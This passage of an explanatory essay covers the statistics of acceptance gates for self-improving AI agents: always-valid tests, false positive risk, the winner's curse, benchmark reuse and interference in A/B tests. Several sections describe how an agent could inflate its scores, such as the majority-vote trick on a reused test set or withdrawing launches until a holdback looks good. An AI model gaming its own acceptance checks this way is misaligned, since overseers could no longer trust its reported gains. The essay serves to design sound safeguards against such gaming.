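q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2q − 1),

which is at most 1 when q is at most one half. Under the null hypothesis, then, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and no clever choice of when to leave the table changes that. Wealth of this kind is an e-process: it never goes negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the experimenter stops.

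Ville's inequality turns this into an error rate. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine a gambler who leaves as soon as their wealth reaches 20. If they had more than a 5% chance of getting there, their average wealth on leaving would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a game that does not favour them. So an agent that adopts a candidate only when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of adopting one that is no better, even if it checks after every task forever.

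With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 20, seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, above the threshold. Ten wins and two losses leave it at 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² ≈ 14.4, below the threshold. The order of the results does not affect this final figure, but if the first eight had all been wins, the agent could have stopped there with a valid result. One divided by the highest wealth so far is an always-valid p-value, so after eight straight wins the p-value is about 0.039.

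With this measure, none of the three stopping decisions inflates the false positive rate. The agent may stop when its wealth reaches 20, extend an inconclusive test by continuing to bet, or drop a candidate whose wealth has collapsed. It may also change λ between rounds, provided that it sets each bet before seeing the outcome. It must not discard a bad run and start again with a wealth of 1, because that is a second attempt with its own chance of error. Some of the acceptance gates proposed for self-improving agents use e-processes to measure evidence.

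### The price

Flexibility about when to stop reduces statistical power. For example, ten wins and two losses would pass an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly twelve decisive tasks (p = 0.019), but not the betting test.

A badly chosen bet is a bigger problem. With λ = 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of decisive tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is clearly better than the incumbent, yet this gambler would probably go broke betting on it. With λ = 0.2, the best constant bet for that candidate, wealth would reach 20 after roughly 150 decisive tasks on average. The error guarantee holds for either bet, so a poor choice of λ risks only missed improvements. Because nobody knows the right bet beforehand, Johari and colleagues in effect spread theirs over a range of possible effect sizes.

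They used data from more than 40,000 past experiments to compare their always-valid test with a fixed-size test designed for exactly the effect each experiment had shown. The always-valid test sometimes finished sooner but could also need two to three times as many users. This comparison favors the fixed-size test, since a real experimenter has to guess the effect. When the guess was off by 30% or 50%, the always-valid test typically needed far fewer users than the fixed-size test.

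### Do stopping rules matter to a Bayesian?

Some statisticians think stopping early needs no correction. A Bayesian analysis starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that a change works before anyone sees data. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data is if the change works than if it does not. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2018) that, from a Bayesian standpoint, running an experiment until the result is significant and then stopping is not cheating.

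Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, prove that posterior odds remain accurate whatever rule the experimenter uses to decide when to stop. For example, if the odds at stopping are 9 to 1 in favour of the change, the chance that it does nothing is 1 in 10. The proof assumes that the prior odds are correct, that the analysis uses all the data collected by then, and that the stopping rule does not depend on future data.

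Georgiev (2024), in *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation*, replies that stopping rules do matter to anyone who wants to tell real effects from false ones. He describes how tempting it is to stop a test when a dashboard shows "99% confidence" next to large daily losses from not launching.

The theorem and the objection are compatible because they concern different probabilities. Deng and colleagues' result is an average over many changes, of which a known share work. The false positive rate is how often a single useless change will pass. Many dashboards display a probability that the candidate is better. If the calculation treats all effect sizes as equally likely beforehand, that probability is one minus the one-sided p-value. Stopping when it first reaches 97.5% is then the same as stopping when the two-sided p-value first falls below 0.05 in the candidate's favour,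 and it inflates the false positive rate by the same amount.

The prior is the weak point for an agent that certifies itself. Suppose it assumes even odds that each idea works, and stops at a Bayes factor of 9. It then calculates that 10% of its successes are false. But if only a quarter of its ideas work, as Berman and colleagues estimate for Optimizely's users, the correct prior odds are 1 to 3, the posterior odds are 3 to 1, and 25% of its successes are false. Deng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior from past experiments, which helps if the new ideas resemble the old ones.

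The Bayes factor itself is less fragile. If the null hypothesis fully specifies how the data behaves, the Bayes factor is a betting wealth of the kind described above, so by Ville's inequality a useless candidate's Bayes factor has at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching 9. This bound suits self-certification better because it does not depend on the prior odds, or on how good the proposer's ideas usually are.

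Meta compared the approaches on 345 experiments, applying three rules on day 7 and checking their recommendations against the decisions on day 14 (Zaidi, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025, *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation*). An informal rule based on the current confidence interval recommended 78 launches, 50 of which no longer looked like improvements by day 14. The always-valid rule recommended 32, of which 17 turned out neutral or negative. A Bayesian rule, which launches a change when the predicted chance of success on day 14 exceeds 90%, recommended 26, of which eight turned out neutral.

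The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian rule, because that rule predicts the day-14 verdict, which can itself be wrong. Still, 17 reversals out of 32 is a poor record for a rule with a 5% false positive rate. Some of the reversals could be due to effects that were real in the first week and then faded. An always-valid p-value protects against stopping at a lucky moment, but not against a gain that disappears after the test ends.

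## What happens when the agent tests hundreds of ideas and keeps the winners?

An always-valid p-value limits the chance that a useless candidate passes its test, but not the number of useless candidates that pass when an agent tests ideas all year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Suppose 90% of 10,000 tested changes do nothing, and each of those has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. The platform would then adopt 225 useless changes a year on average, even if every test were run perfectly.

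The damage depends on whether each test uses new data. A live experiment draws new traffic, so the luck in one test is independent of the luck in the next. But a benchmark reuses the same tasks, so an agent that sees its scores can gradually learn what happens to score well on them.

### How many of the winners are real?

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas on fresh traffic and 100 of them truly help. With 80% power, it detects 80 of these. The other 900 ideas do nothing. At the usual 5% significance level, half of the false positives favour the candidate, so 2.5% of the useless ideas, or 22.5 on average, also win. Of the 102.5 winners, 22% are false. This share is the false positive risk. If u is the share of useless ideas and a is the chance that a useless idea wins, then

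false positive risk = a × u / (a × u + power × (1 − u)).

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, applied this formula to success rates that companies and practitioners had published.

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that help | False positive risk at 80% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
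| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These figures are rough, since companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Low power makes the risk worse because small tests miss most of the good ideas, while useless ones win as often as they do in larger tests. Kohavi and colleagues cite a published test of two web pages. Three of 82 visitors to the old page took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 on the new one, a rise of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. The test had only 3% power to detect a 10% improvement, which would already be large. Even at Microsoft's success rate, the false positive risk would be 63%.

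An agent does not know what share of its ideas are useless, but it can estimate this from how often it wins. A test wins with probability a × u + power × (1 − u). Setting this equal to the observed win rate gives

u = (power − win rate) / (power − a).

AgentX ran 100 live tests, and ten ideas qualified for rollout. At 80% power, u = (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.025) ≈ 0.903, so about 9.7% of the tested ideas were good. The false positive risk is 0.025 × 0.903 / 0.10, or about 23%, so about two of the ten winners did nothing. This is only an illustration, because the power of Kuaishou's tests is an assumption and AgentX also requires a minimum gain, which should screen out some lucky results. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only ten winners. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 5% to 18%, which corresponds to a false positive risk of 49% down to 11%.

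The assumed power of the tests matters little here, because 100 useless ideas produce 2.5 false wins on average whatever the power is. That is a quarter of the ten wins AgentX found. The 2.5% chance that a useless idea wins matters far more. If the evaluation agent in effect looked at each test ten times without a stricter threshold, that chance would rise to about 10%, and 100 useless ideas would produce about ten winners, as many as AgentX reported. The required minimum gain makes this extreme case unlikely, but the number of winners alone isn't enough to rule it out.

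The false positive risk also falls when more of the tested ideas are good. *AgentX* reports a separate study in which the system combined parts of published recommendation models into 214 new designs. Of these, 180 finished training and 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model on public datasets. Twenty-two went on to live tests, where five had positive results and two passed the launch review. The same calculation for five wins in 22 tests gives a false positive risk of about 8%. This figure is rough because there were so few tests, but it fits the idea that screening on stored data raises the share of good candidates in live tests.

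The same arithmetic can be used to check reported successes. Suppose a company reports that its shopping agent won seven live tests out of seven. If a third of ideas help and the tests have 80% power, each test has a 28% chance of winning, and seven straight wins would happen about once in 7,000 attempts. But an agent that ran 25 tests would win about seven on average, so the first question for the company is how many tests the agent ran. Easy gains on a neglected product or a metric that almost any change would raise could also explain the record.

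### Stricter thresholds and second tests

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests and the usual level of 0.05, an idea passes only if its p-value is below 0.0005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. But a test designed for 80% power at 0.05 has only about 25% power at 0.0005, so the agent would miss about three-quarters of its good ideas.

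Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the expected share of discoveries that are false instead. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, and so on up to 0.05 for the hundredth. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. For example, it accepts at least ten results if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.005 or less. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5% or below.

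Both methods require the total number of tests, but an agent that keeps generating ideas has no final total. Some acceptance gates for self-improving systems therefore spread an error budget over an open-ended series of tests.

Repeating the winners on new users is simpler. In the AgentX illustration, about 2.3 of the ten winners are useless and 7.7 are real improvements. If each winner is tested again with the same power, an average of 0.06 useless ideas and 6.2 real improvements pass, and the false positive risk falls from 23% to about 1%. The extra traffic is modest because only ten of the 100 ideas need a second test. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says Airbnb's search team set its threshold at 0.01 and repeated any test whose p-value fell between 0.01 and 0.10.

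*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) argues that if testing and launching cost nothing, deciding by p-values is far from the best way for Netflix to maximise its returns. A false positive costs the company nothing if the change has no effect, while rejecting a good change loses the gain. If true effects are spread evenly around zero, the better bet is the greedy gate, which picks the version with the higher measured score, however small its lead.

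This is a good argument for adopting changes but a poor one for certifying them, because a bet can be worth taking even when the evidence that it will pay off is weak. The argument also assumes that adopting a change has no downside, which fits self-modification badly because each useless edit makes the code longer and later edits have to build on it. If the average idea does some harm, an edit needs a measured gain above zero to be worth adopting, even as a bet.

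### Why winners look better than they are

A real improvement also tends to look larger than it is if the agent picked it for its result. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) attributes this winner's curse to selection favouring treatments whose results are high partly because of noise.

Suppose a change truly raises a metric by 0.05%, and the test measures this with a standard error of 0.03%. To be significant, the measured gain must exceed 1.96 × 0.03%, or about 0.059%, which is already more than the true effect. The change can only win if luck is on its side. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, an analysis of Amazon's experiments, gives the average overstatement among winners. If s is the standard error, t the threshold and d the true effect, it is

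s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (t − d) / s.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ is the area under it to the right of z. In the example, z is 0.29 and the overstatement is 0.03%, so the winning results average 0.08%.

| True effect | Chance of a significant gain | Average measured gain when it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.070% |
| 0.05% | 38% | 0.080% |
| 0.10% | 92% | 0.105% |

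The winner's curse nearly disappears when the true effect is large compared with the noise. For small effects, the size of a winning result is weak evidence of whether the change works, because winners with no effect show an average gain of 0.070% and winners with a real effect show 0.080%. The confidence interval does not help either, because when a change with no effect wins, its interval always excludes the true value, zero.

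An agent that plans from such results will also overestimate the power of its repeat tests. If it takes the measured 0.08% as the true effect, it will calculate that a repeat test has 76% power, when the real figure is 38%. It might then discard a change that works because the replication failed.

### Adding up the gains

When companies add up the measured gains of everything they launched, as they often do, they also add up the overstatements. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas with a standard error of 0.03%, and ten have a true effect of 0.05% while the rest do nothing. On average, 3.8 good ideas and 2.3 useless ones win. Their measured gains total about 0.46%, but the true total is 0.19%, or 41% of the measured total.

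Kessler found almost the same ratio for the tests that met the launch criteria at Amazon in 2023, using a Bayesian correction. The corrected total was 41.3% of the simple sum. The method assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, which past experiments can be used to estimate. For a test with squared standard error s², the corrected effect is

w × measured effect + (1 − w) × m, where w = v / (v + s²).

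The noisier the test, the closer the adjusted estimate is to the average gain from past ideas. If that average is zero (m = 0) and the variance of the ideas' true gains equals the variance of the test's noise (v = s²), a measured gain of 0.08% is adjusted to 0.04%.

The usual 95% confidence interval for Amazon's simple sum was only plus or minus 3%, even though the sum may have been more than double the true total. Adding more launches reduces the random error relative to the total, but the bias remains. The correction also changed the ranking of teams, leaving one product group with 58% of its measured gains and another with only 20%. These figures are estimates, because the true totals are unknown. In Kessler's simulations, though, the correction was less accurate than the simple sum only when the company assumed a variance less than a quarter of the true one.

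*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen of Airbnb, 2018) instead estimates the bias in the total and subtracts it. The estimate comes from a formula like the one above, with each measured effect in place of the unknown true effect. A reader who sent Andrew Gelman a post about this work doubted that the correction was very effective. That doubt is reasonable in the example with 100 ideas, where the true bias is 0.27 points but the correction would subtract 0.37 on average, because it treats the noise in 90 useless ideas as real variation. Gelman's *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* recommends a multilevel model, which, like Kessler's, estimates all the effects together.

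Summed gains are a risky target for an agent as well as a biased estimate, because a developer who rewards total measured gain is partly rewarding the agent for running many small, noisy tests. Choosing an acceptance rule by its past results can also reward noise. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a rule can seem to perform well on past experiments by exploiting chance patterns, and that adding more experiments does not remove this bias when each one is limited in size. An agent that replays its old tests to find the acceptance rule with the largest measured gain could therefore pick one that fits the noise.

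AgentX's eight main-feed launches averaged about 0.07% each in app time. In its ranking experiment, watch-time gains half that size were indistinguishable from chance. App time and watch time are different metrics, but the comparison suggests that the average launch was not far above the smallest gain Kuaishou's tests can detect, where the winner's curse is strong. If the reported total of 0.561% is a simple sum and Amazon's ratio applied, the true gain would be about 0.23%. Kuaishou's ratio could well be higher or lower.

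Wang and colleagues list nine improvements to YouTube, seven on the watch page and two elsewhere on the site, but do not say how many live tests produced them. Four of the watch-page changes showed significant gains on the site-wide metric, totaling 0.22%. If the true effects of the agents' candidates varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02%, Kessler's formula would reduce this total to about 0.12%. The 0.02% is a guess, which a team with access to the full journal could replace with an estimate.

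Selection matters much less for the strongest results. On the second part of the site, a new network architecture raised the local metric by 1.10%, with a confidence interval from 0.98% to 1.22%. That is about 18 standard errors above zero, while the best of 200 useless changes would reach only 2.7 on average. Two of the watch-page changes are also about 2.7 standard errors above zero on the site-wide metric, although both are more than four above zero on the page's own metric.

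The finding that the agents' improvements beat 64% of manual launches on the site-wide metric needs similar care. The winner's curse inflates the measured gains of both groups. If a smaller share of the agents' ideas work than of the manual ones, luck accounts for more of the agents' measured gains, and the 64% figure is too high.

### Checking the total with a holdback

A company can avoid these corrections by measuring the total effect of its shipped changes directly. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes doing this by keeping a small group of users on a version without any of the shipped changes and comparing them with everyone else. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* reports that most teams working on Facebook's core app hold out 1 to 5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect of the features shipped in that time, then release the group and start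 a new one. Etsy, which acknowledges that its A/B tests overestimate the effects of the changes it selects, keeps a small part of its traffic out of experiments for a quarter.

If the company sets up the holdback before it knows which changes will win and reports the result whatever it is, there is no selection, so there is no winner's curse. The comparison also accounts for overlap. If two changes each add 0.05% by fixing the same problem, their separate test results add up to 0.10%, but the holdback measures the 0.05% that users get.

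A small holdback is usually precise enough. Suppose an ordinary test gives each version 10% of users and has a standard error of 0.03%. Over the same period, comparing a 5% holdback with the other 95% of users would give almost the same standard error, and a 2% holdback would give one of about 0.05%. Either holdback would easily be precise enough to distinguish a total gain of 0.56% from one of 0.23%. Kuaishou seems to run something similar, since *AgentX* mentions ideas rejected because a "holdout combo experiment" was already using the setting they needed.

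The method has drawbacks: engineers have to keep the old version working, and the held-out users go without real improvements for months. The result also measures all the launches together, so it cannot show which of ten did nothing. An agent that rewrites itself can be tested the same way, by freezing the original agent and continuing to send it a few percent of incoming tasks. The agent should not be able to act on that comparison before it ends, because if it withdraws launches until the total looks good, the holdback becomes another test that it selects on.

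### One test set, used again and again

Coding and research agents rarely get fresh data for each candidate. They reuse the same benchmark or validation set for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and each result influences the next proposal.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing about them submits 400 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will score about 54.7%, which is the winner's curse again. But the agent can score much higher by reversing every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, then answering each question by majority vote among all 400 sheets. Each sheet is now right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small gains into a score of about 69%. The agent would still score about 50% on new questions.

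Blum and Hardt (2015) described this trick in *The Ladder*, a paper about machine learning competitions. It is an extreme case of adaptive overfitting, in which earlier scores on a test set shape later candidates, so that they fit the set's chance features. With n questions, the false gain from picking the best of k unrelated candidates grows roughly with √(log k / n), while the false gain from the voting trick grows much faster, with √(k / n). Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat combines small advantages, some of them due to luck, if it keeps every edit that raises the score and builds the next version from those edits.

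*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to use the same test data many times. The agent has a training set that it may study freely and a holdout set that it never sees. For each candidate, an algorithm checks whether the scores on the two sets differ by more than a threshold, to which it adds random noise. If they don't, it returns the training score, which the agent could have calculated itself, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they do, it returns the holdout score, also with random noise added. It can return holdout scores only a fixed number of times before the holdout has to be replaced.

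Dwork and colleagues tried this on random data in which no variable predicted the outcome. When an analyst chose variables by checking them against an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was more than 60%. With their algorithm, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, gives out less information. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the best score. This defeats the voting trick because nearly all the random sheets get the same reply.

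An acceptance gate can work in much the same way by telling the proposer only whether each candidate was accepted. Suppose the gate judges 100 candidates on 10,000 tasks and accepts at most five. If the proposer learns nothing else about the tasks, its next candidate can depend only on the sequence of yes and no answers so far. There are about 1.3 billion such sequences, so there are at most 1.3 billion possible candidates. The margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. With 95% probability, every possible candidate has a measured success rate within 3.5 percentage points of its true rate. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, the same calculation gives 2.0 points.

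It is hard to keep the proposer from learning more than a yes or no from each test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents read their own benchmark logs, which contain far more information than that. YouTube's offline agent sees every past score, but new user data arrives every day, so it is not working against a single fixed dataset.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than roughly n³ adaptively chosen questions from n data points. Steinke and Ullman later lowered the limit to about n². With 1,000 tasks, n² is a million, but this is not an exact allowance because the results ignore constant factors. They also concern the worst case, in which the questions are designed to expose the data. The limit matters little for an agent that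 runs a few hundred tests on a large benchmark, but a small benchmark is a more immediate problem.

AgentX uses a more practical safeguard in its offline work on models by checking why a change helped. Before each experiment, the agent states how the change should work and what the training logs should show if it does. In one case, a new component raised the accuracy score by 0.0003, but the logs showed that the component had been almost completely switched off throughout training, so the system did not count the gain. After a one-line repair, the component worked as intended and the score rose by 0.0022. Before the system passes a lesson on to later rounds, two independent runs must also support it, and another agent tries to refute the claimed explanation. These checks do not guarantee a limit on the error rate, and a language model can invent a convincing explanation for noise, although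 requiring a prediction in advance makes that harder.

### Has reuse done much harm so far?

Human researchers have reused the same test sets for years, with less damage than the theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and the models with the best old scores tended to lose the least. If researchers had been fitting the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most, so accuracy probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder.

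*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while the final ranking uses another part. Scores on the two parts mostly agreed closely, even though many entrants had submitted repeatedly.

This is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set is fairly safe, but it applies less well to agents with small test sets. The image benchmarks had 10,000 or more test images each, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 50 Polyglot tasks in its search. Suppose 80 agents all had a true success rate of 30% and each took 50 tasks. If their results were independent, the best would score about 46%. Real agents share tasks and code, so their results are correlated and the effect is smaller, but picking the best score can still inflate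 it badly, even without any clever adaptation.

The measured gaps for agents vary. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot shrank from 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search to 16.5 on the full benchmark of 225. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the 175 unseen tasks was probably closer to 14 points. The second image classifier that Wu and colleagues tested lost its whole gain on new draws, and most of the AutoRSE agents that worked on IntSR ended up below their starting point.

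*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this lowers agents' results on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions. The agents write many solutions and submit the one with the best validation score. Submitting the one with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is itself the winner's curse, since the solution with the best test score was probably also lucky on the test. But the agents had often written a solution good enough for a medal and submitted a different one because of their own validation results.

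## Do the old and new versions affect each other during the test?

Stricter thresholds, always-valid p-values and fresh data protect an experimenter against luck, but not against a candidate that changes the incumbent's results during the test. The test compares two groups that use the system side by side, while the decision to adopt depends on comparing everyone having the candidate with everyone having the incumbent. These comparisons agree only if each unit's outcome depends on its own version and not on the versions other units get. This condition is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails when there is interference, meaning that one group's treatment affects the other group's outcomes.

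Suppose a ride-hailing firm has enough drivers for 100 rides an hour, but its riders want more. The firm gives a random half of the riders a faster booking screen. That half takes 55 rides an hour, and the other half, finding fewer free cars, takes 45. The test shows a gain of 55/45 − 1, or 22%. After full rollout, the firm still sells 100 rides an hour because it has the same number of drivers.

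The random assignment worked correctly here. Repeating the test on new riders would give 22% again, and a larger test would give a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong answer. So an agent that tests hundreds of ideas and keeps the winners can repeat the tests to remove ideas that won by chance, but this won't remove ideas that won by making the other group's results worse.

### Competition for a shared supply

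Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured this effect at Airbnb, a home-rental site, in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020). The test raised the fee that guests pay on some listings and lowered it on others. A guest put off by a more expensive listing could book a cheaper one, so a single switch counted as a lost booking in one group and an extra booking in the other.

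To measure this interference, the team grouped similar listings into clusters and ran two experiments at once. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomized the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee, so close competitors changed together. The team estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect in the listing-by-listing test. The higher fee did reduce bookings, but by about a third less than that test suggested. Earlier studies of online marketplaces had found effects overstated by up to 100%.

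A second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, shows how hard interference is to detect. The estimated share was larger, at 54%, but the team could not distinguish it from zero. Only some hosts act on a suggestion, which makes any effect harder to measure.

Agents can compete in the same way. In the customer-support example, both versions might pass hard requests to the same human team. A candidate that passes on more of them would resolve more requests while the incumbent's customers waited longer, so the test would overstate the gain. If both versions read and write the same notes, the candidate's useful notes also help the incumbent, and the test understates the gain. Coding agents avoid most of this interference if each version works on its benchmark tasks in a fresh, separate copy of the environment.

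### Learning from each other's data

In recommendation systems, the old and new versions also share training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a site that ranks videos by predictions of whether the viewer will finish the video and how long they will watch. If the new version puts more weight on watching time, it shows its users more long videos. Those users' behaviour enters the shared training data and changes the predictions, so the old version's users get different recommendations too.

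In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. Their model separates what an algorithm achieves by itself from what it gains by training on user data. Suppose the incumbent gets 50 clicks per 1,000 recommendations by itself and the candidate gets 52. The incumbent shows a wide range of videos, so training on its users' data adds 10 clicks. Training on the candidate's narrower data adds only 6.

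| | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same version | 50 + 10 = 60 | 52 + 6 = 58 | −2 |
| Half each, pooled data | 50 + 8 = 58 | 52 + 8 = 60 | +2 |
| Half each, separate data | 50 + 5 = 55 | 52 + 3 = 55 | 0 |

With pooled data, the worse version wins the test. If data helps both versions equally, as it does here, the bias in an even split is the learning gain from the incumbent's data minus the gain from the candidate's, or 10 − 6 = 4 clicks. The bias therefore favors whichever version produces less useful data. Separating the data halves the bias in this example. Some bias remains because each version now learns from half as many users, which hurts the incumbent more.

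Brennan and colleagues simulated tests with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the tests exaggerated how often users took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. They also found signs of the bias in a real test on a large recommendation system, which promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with new content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had it. This correlation does not measure how wrong the test's result was, but leaking training data would produce the same pattern.

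*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that a test can pick the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little. Its example is a site that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Suppose one company satisfies 80% of its customers and another 20%, and an algorithm tries each once, then always recommends the one with the higher average. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company's first customer is unhappy and the bad company's is happy. The algorithm then recommends the bad company forever, because the good company's average stays at zero and the bad company's can never fall that low.

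If an algorithm that never explores shares data with one that keeps trying both companies, it soon receives the good company's later ratings and switches to that company. It benefits from the other algorithm's exploration without having to recommend the bad company sometimes, so it wins the test. Once it is fully adopted, no algorithm is exploring. If the worse algorithm's fault is exploring too much, the test still picks the right one. An agent looking for quick gains in a ranking formula could easily find a change that reduces exploration, which would win the test but do harm after adoption.

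Small tests can also understate a candidate's benefit. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format at the games platform Roblox. It had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards, possibly because creators then redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to the ranking formula also showed larger gains after launch. The paper gives no figures for either case, and other changes after launch could have contributed. Still, the error is in the opposite direction from the one in the ride example, so an agent cannot correct for interference by discounting every gain.

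### Many tests at once

Companies running hundreds of tests usually let each user take part in several, so the tests can interact. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Suppose red text gains 2 clicks on the old grey background and loses 10 on the red one. If half the users see each background, the text test shows an average loss of 4 clicks. The company would then reject red text, even though it helps on the grey background, which the company is likely to keep.

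Interactions between simultaneous tests seem to be rare. Microsoft examined four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For every pair of tests running on a chosen day, it checked whether the effect of one depended on which version the user had in the other. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, three products showed no interactions. The fourth showed them in one in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric, and none of these turned a significant gain into a significant loss. The check could have missed small differences, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other, but these seldom change a decision to launch.

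Agents' tests may collide more often than this. Most of the ideas AgentX rejected before coding needed a setting that was already in use, which suggests the agents kept returning to the same settings. *AgentX* proposes checking which settings are free before the brainstorm agent starts. This would save work but also steer the search towards settings nobody is testing.

AgentX gives its tests mutually exclusive groups of users, so two tests can't change the same setting for the same person. It assigns people by user ID, or by device ID if they are not logged in, so that they keep the same version between visits. When several groups are available, the agent picks those whose past behaviour matches best. This also helps with carryover, which is when an earlier test still affects users after it ends. Users who had a bad version last month may still visit less often, and a new test that reuses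 the old groups would start with that difference. Reassigning users at random also deals with this, because it spreads the leftover effect over both groups.

Exclusive groups still draw on the same videos and creators, and they also share training data if the ranking models train on everyone's viewing. The published traffic rules cover only users and settings. Separating the groups also doesn't remove interactions between changes. If one group tests red text and another tests a red background, both changes may win, and nobody sees red text on a red background until the company launches both. A holdback group could reveal the damage, but only after launch.

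Separating the tests also makes each one less precise. If the users were split evenly among the 60 tests that AgentX ran at once, each test's standard error would be almost eight times as large as if it used everyone.

### Keeping the versions apart

Cluster randomisation assigns whole sets of units that affect each other, such as similar listings or countries, to one version. It deals with interference inside a cluster but not between clusters. It is less precise than assigning individuals because the members of a cluster resemble each other. With m units per cluster and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of about

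1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose the 4,000 customers in the support example belong to 40 client companies of 100 customers each, with a correlation of 0.02 between customers of the same company. The variance increases by a factor of 2.98, so the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 2.6. The confidence interval for the four-point gain now runs from about −1.2 to 9.2 points. Because this interval includes zero, the gain is no longer statistically significant.

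A switchback test gives everyone the same version and alternates between versions over time. The ride-hailing firm would sell 100 rides an hour under either screen and see that nothing had changed. But *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that precision depends on the number of assignments, and a system with millions of users may switch only once a day. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops tests that compare the actual schedule with others that chance could have produced. If six days are split evenly between two versions, there are only 20 possible schedules, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

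Carryover makes switchback tests slower still. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that the error of a standard design shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the test, compared with T^(−1/2) without carryover. Halving the error therefore takes a test eight times as long instead of four. Discarding the first part of each period, while the system settles, recovers most of the loss. This works if the old version's influence fades quickly, but a model trained on the candidate's data on Monday is still affected by that data on Tuesday, when the incumbent returns. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against the design where carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly.

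The direct remedy for symbiosis bias is to train each version only on its own users' data. Si simulated this for the video site, with 1.28 million users per test and 100 repetitions. With pooled data, the estimated effect on watching time was 0.059 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across repetitions. Separate data cut the average error to 0.008 but raised the standard deviation to 0.042. The usual formula still gave a standard error of 0.008, so the confidence intervals were about five times too narrow.

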